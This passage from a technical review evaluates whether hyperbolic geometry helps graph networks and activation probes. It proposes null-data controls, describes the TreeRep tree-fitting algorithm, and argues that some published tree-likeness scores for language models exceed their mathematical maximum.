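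Katsman and Gilbert then built a task that does require the graph. It uses a tree of 1,111 nodes with random features, in which each inner node has ten children. HyboNet scored 68.4 at predicting the tree's links, compared with 55.5 for a flat graph network and 54.4 for the network without the graph. They therefore claim only that the usual benchmarks couldn't show the value of curvature.

Naddeo, Linkerhägner and colleagues (2026) come closest to a reply in *Hyperbolic Graph Neural Networks Under the Microscope*. They argue that for hyperbolic geometry to help, the graph must be tree-like and the task must reward the network for preserving distances in the tree. They trained networks, including a flat version of HyboNet with the same architecture, to predict path lengths between nodes in a 781-node tree. The hyperbolic networks had much lower errors than the flat ones in three dimensions,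 but by 128 dimensions all the networks were about equal. On a square grid, the flat networks did better. In one hyperbolic network with adjustable curvature, training brought the curvature close to zero on the grid but not on the tree.

Extra dimensions didn't always let flat networks match hyperbolic ones. When the task was to predict each node's distance from the root, the hyperbolic networks had average errors of 0.07 and 0.08 with up to 128 dimensions, compared with 0.21 and 0.47 for two flat networks. Flat space can store that distance in a single coordinate, so a lack of room can't explain the flat networks' larger errors. The distance was presumably easier for the hyperbolic networks to learn.

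On real data, Naddeo and colleagues found gains in predicting links on the most tree-like graphs but almost none in classifying nodes. Katsman and Gilbert found that the hyperbolic networks' advantage on Disease, the exception in their results, nearly disappeared after they corrected errors in how the dataset was split into training and test data. The hyperbolic networks then scored 90.5 and a flat graph network 89.5, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs.

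Naddeo, Azevedo and Toschi (2025), in *Do We Need Curved Spaces?*, report that flat networks were better than hyperbolic ones at classifying whole trees by their branching pattern, with every type of node feature they tried. To match the number of parameters, they gave the flat network three dimensions and the hyperbolic one two. They also found that the exponential map, which can be used to map activations into hyperbolic space, made one set of features represent the tree less accurately. These features came from a 200-dimensional flat layout, and their rank correlation with distances in the tree fell from 0.975 before the map to 0.863 after it.

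### A test procedure for activations

The following checks would help show whether a hierarchy in a hyperbolic map or probe comes from the activations, and whether the curvature helped find it.

1. Run the whole method on null data with the same mean and covariance as the activations. To make a null point, draw a random normal number for each principal component, multiply it by the square root of that component's eigenvalue, and add the result to the mean. The null data have the same effective number of dimensions, so this check excludes branches that come from nearly equal distances. Some null points should also take their lengths from real activations, in case unusually long vectors create false depth. If the activations form clusters, a second null dataset should keep the clusters but move their centres at random, because some algorithms join unrelated clusters into a tree. A claim about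 the eigenvalues themselves needs a different control, since the null data share them.

2. For a probe, assign the items to random positions in the same tree, retrain, and test on items that the probe has not seen. This excludes a tree that the probe learned from its labels. It is important to shuffle the items, not the separate distances. Naddeo and colleagues (in the 2026 study) shuffled the distances between pairs and found that the hyperbolic advantage vanished. But shuffled distances no longer form a tree, so that control can't reveal whether a hyperbolic probe finds every tree easier to fit, including an invented one.

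3. Train a matched Euclidean baseline with the same dimensions, loss, training time and amount of tuning. This separates the effect of curvature from that of everything else in the method. A simpler flat method is worth adding, since a constant direction did about as well as the hyperbolic probe in the entropy-steering experiment, although the flat probe did not.

4. Give the flat method more dimensions, for example 8, 16, 64 and 128. If it catches up, the hyperbolic version saves dimensions but doesn't reveal a hierarchy that flat methods miss.

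5. Repeat the analysis at several curvatures, including zero, and report every score. This prevents the researcher from choosing whichever curvature draws the clearest tree. The check works only if the objective fixes the scale of the distances. Otherwise the points can spread out as the curvature falls, as they did in HyCoCLIP, and the layout stays the same.

6. Report the dimensionless radius u, including its median, its highest values and the share of points above 0.84. This identifies a nominally hyperbolic map that is really almost flat. The map should first have its centre in the middle of the data, because a small cluster near the rim has a large u even though the distances within it are almost flat. A large u is not evidence of a hierarchy, since the exponential map sends long noise vectors far out too.

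7. Repeat the analysis with different random seeds and different samples of the data. Two maps can differ by a rotation or a change of centre and still agree, so it is better to compare their tables of pairwise distances than their pictures. This excludes branches that depend on the starting positions.

8. Fit a tree directly to the distances between the activations, without using hyperbolic space, and check whether it has the same branches as the map.

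A negative result also needs a check. Researchers can plant trees of known strength in the null data to find how strong a tree must be for the method to detect it. In the vision-language audit, planted effects showed that the shuffle control often misses gaps of less than 13.5 points.

### Fitting a tree without a map

Sonthalia and Gilbert (2020), in *Tree! I am no Tree! I am a Low Dimensional Hyperbolic Embedding*, offer a fast algorithm for the last check, called TreeRep. It starts with any three points x, y and z and joins them to a new hub. The edge from x to the hub has length

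½ ( d(x, y) + d(x, z) − d(y, z) ),

and the same formula gives the other two edges. For leaves 1, 2 and 5 of the eight-leaf tree, the squared distances between activations are 2, 6 and 6. The formula gives edges of 1, 1 and 5, which is correct, because the hub is the parent of leaves 1 and 2, and leaf 5 is five edges away from it.

TreeRep then sorts every other point into one of seven zones, depending on which of the four nodes or three edges it should attach to, and repeats the process inside each zone. If the distances come from a tree, it recovers that tree exactly. If they don't, the error in placing a point relative to the three starting points is bounded by δ, which measures how far the distances depart from those of a tree, but Sonthalia and Gilbert give no error bound for the finished tree. TreeRep chooses its starting points at random, so they average their results over 20 runs.

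On gene measurements from mouse brain cells, the trees had an average distortion of 0.117, compared with 0.294 for a two-dimensional hyperbolic map made with Nickel and Kiela's method. The trees were also tens of thousands of times faster to compute. A newer paper, *Bridging Arbitrary and Tree Metrics via Differentiable Gromov Hyperbolicity* (2025), addresses the problem with a smooth version of δ that an algorithm can reduce step by step.

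TreeRep always returns a tree, so its output, like a map, should be compared with results from null data. For points that are all equally far apart, it returns a star with no distortion, so low distortion is not evidence of branching. The lengths of the inner edges are more informative, because they are zero in a star and should be very short in high-dimensional noise compared with the edges leading to the leaves. A branch is more convincing if its inner edge is much longer than those in trees fitted to the null data and appears in most of the 20 runs. Squared distances are also worth trying, in case the network represents a tree by perpendicular steps.

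### Caution about tree-likeness scores

Papers often quote a low tree-likeness score to justify using hyperbolic space. The *Hyperbolicity Atlas* of Yang and colleagues is the largest collection of such scores for language models, with more than 800,000 measurements. It reports middle-layer medians of about 0.995, but the published formula can't give more than 0.5 for any set of distances.

To see why, let D be the largest distance in the data, take any four points w, x, y and z, and suppose that d(w, z) + d(x, y) is the largest of the three sums in the four-point test. Going from w to z through x or through y can't be shorter than going directly, so

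d(w, z) ≤ d(w, x) + d(x, z) and d(w, z) ≤ d(w, y) + d(y, z).

Adding these inequalities shows that 2d(w, z) is at most the total of the other two sums, so the larger of those two is at least d(w, z). The largest sum, d(x, y) + d(w, z), therefore exceeds the second-largest by at most d(x, y), which is at most D. Half this gap is at most D/2, and dividing by D gives a score of at most 0.5. Four nodes joined in a ring reach this limit when distance is the number of edges on the shortest path.

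Yang and colleagues used Euclidean distances, for which the limit is even lower, at 0.293. The corners of a square reach this score, and Ptolemy's inequality, which relates the distances between any four points in flat space, implies that no other arrangement exceeds it. The last-layer medians in their tables range from 0.405 to 0.694, so they are impossible too.

A missing factor of 2 wouldn't explain the discrepancy. The usual score, which *Hyperbolic Image Embeddings* (2019) and *Hyperbolic Genome Embeddings* both use, doubles δ to give a range of 0 to 1, but with Euclidean distances the doubled score still can't exceed 0.586. Until someone identifies the calculation behind the published values, differences between layers or models can't support a claim about hierarchy.

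Even when calculated correctly, a score much closer to 0 than to 1 is weak evidence that data are hyperbolic, because Euclidean data can't score above 0.586 and high-dimensional noise scores close to 0. *Hyperbolic Image Embeddings* measured Euclidean distances between image features and described the data as highly hyperbolic because of such scores.

*Characterizing Hyperbolicity in Graphs* (2026) points out the further problem that δ for a finite graph depends mainly on the graph's diameter rather than its geometry. It proposes a scale on which trees score 0 and large lattices approach 1. This gives the upper end a clear meaning, but low scores should still be compared with those of null data, because a star also scores 0.
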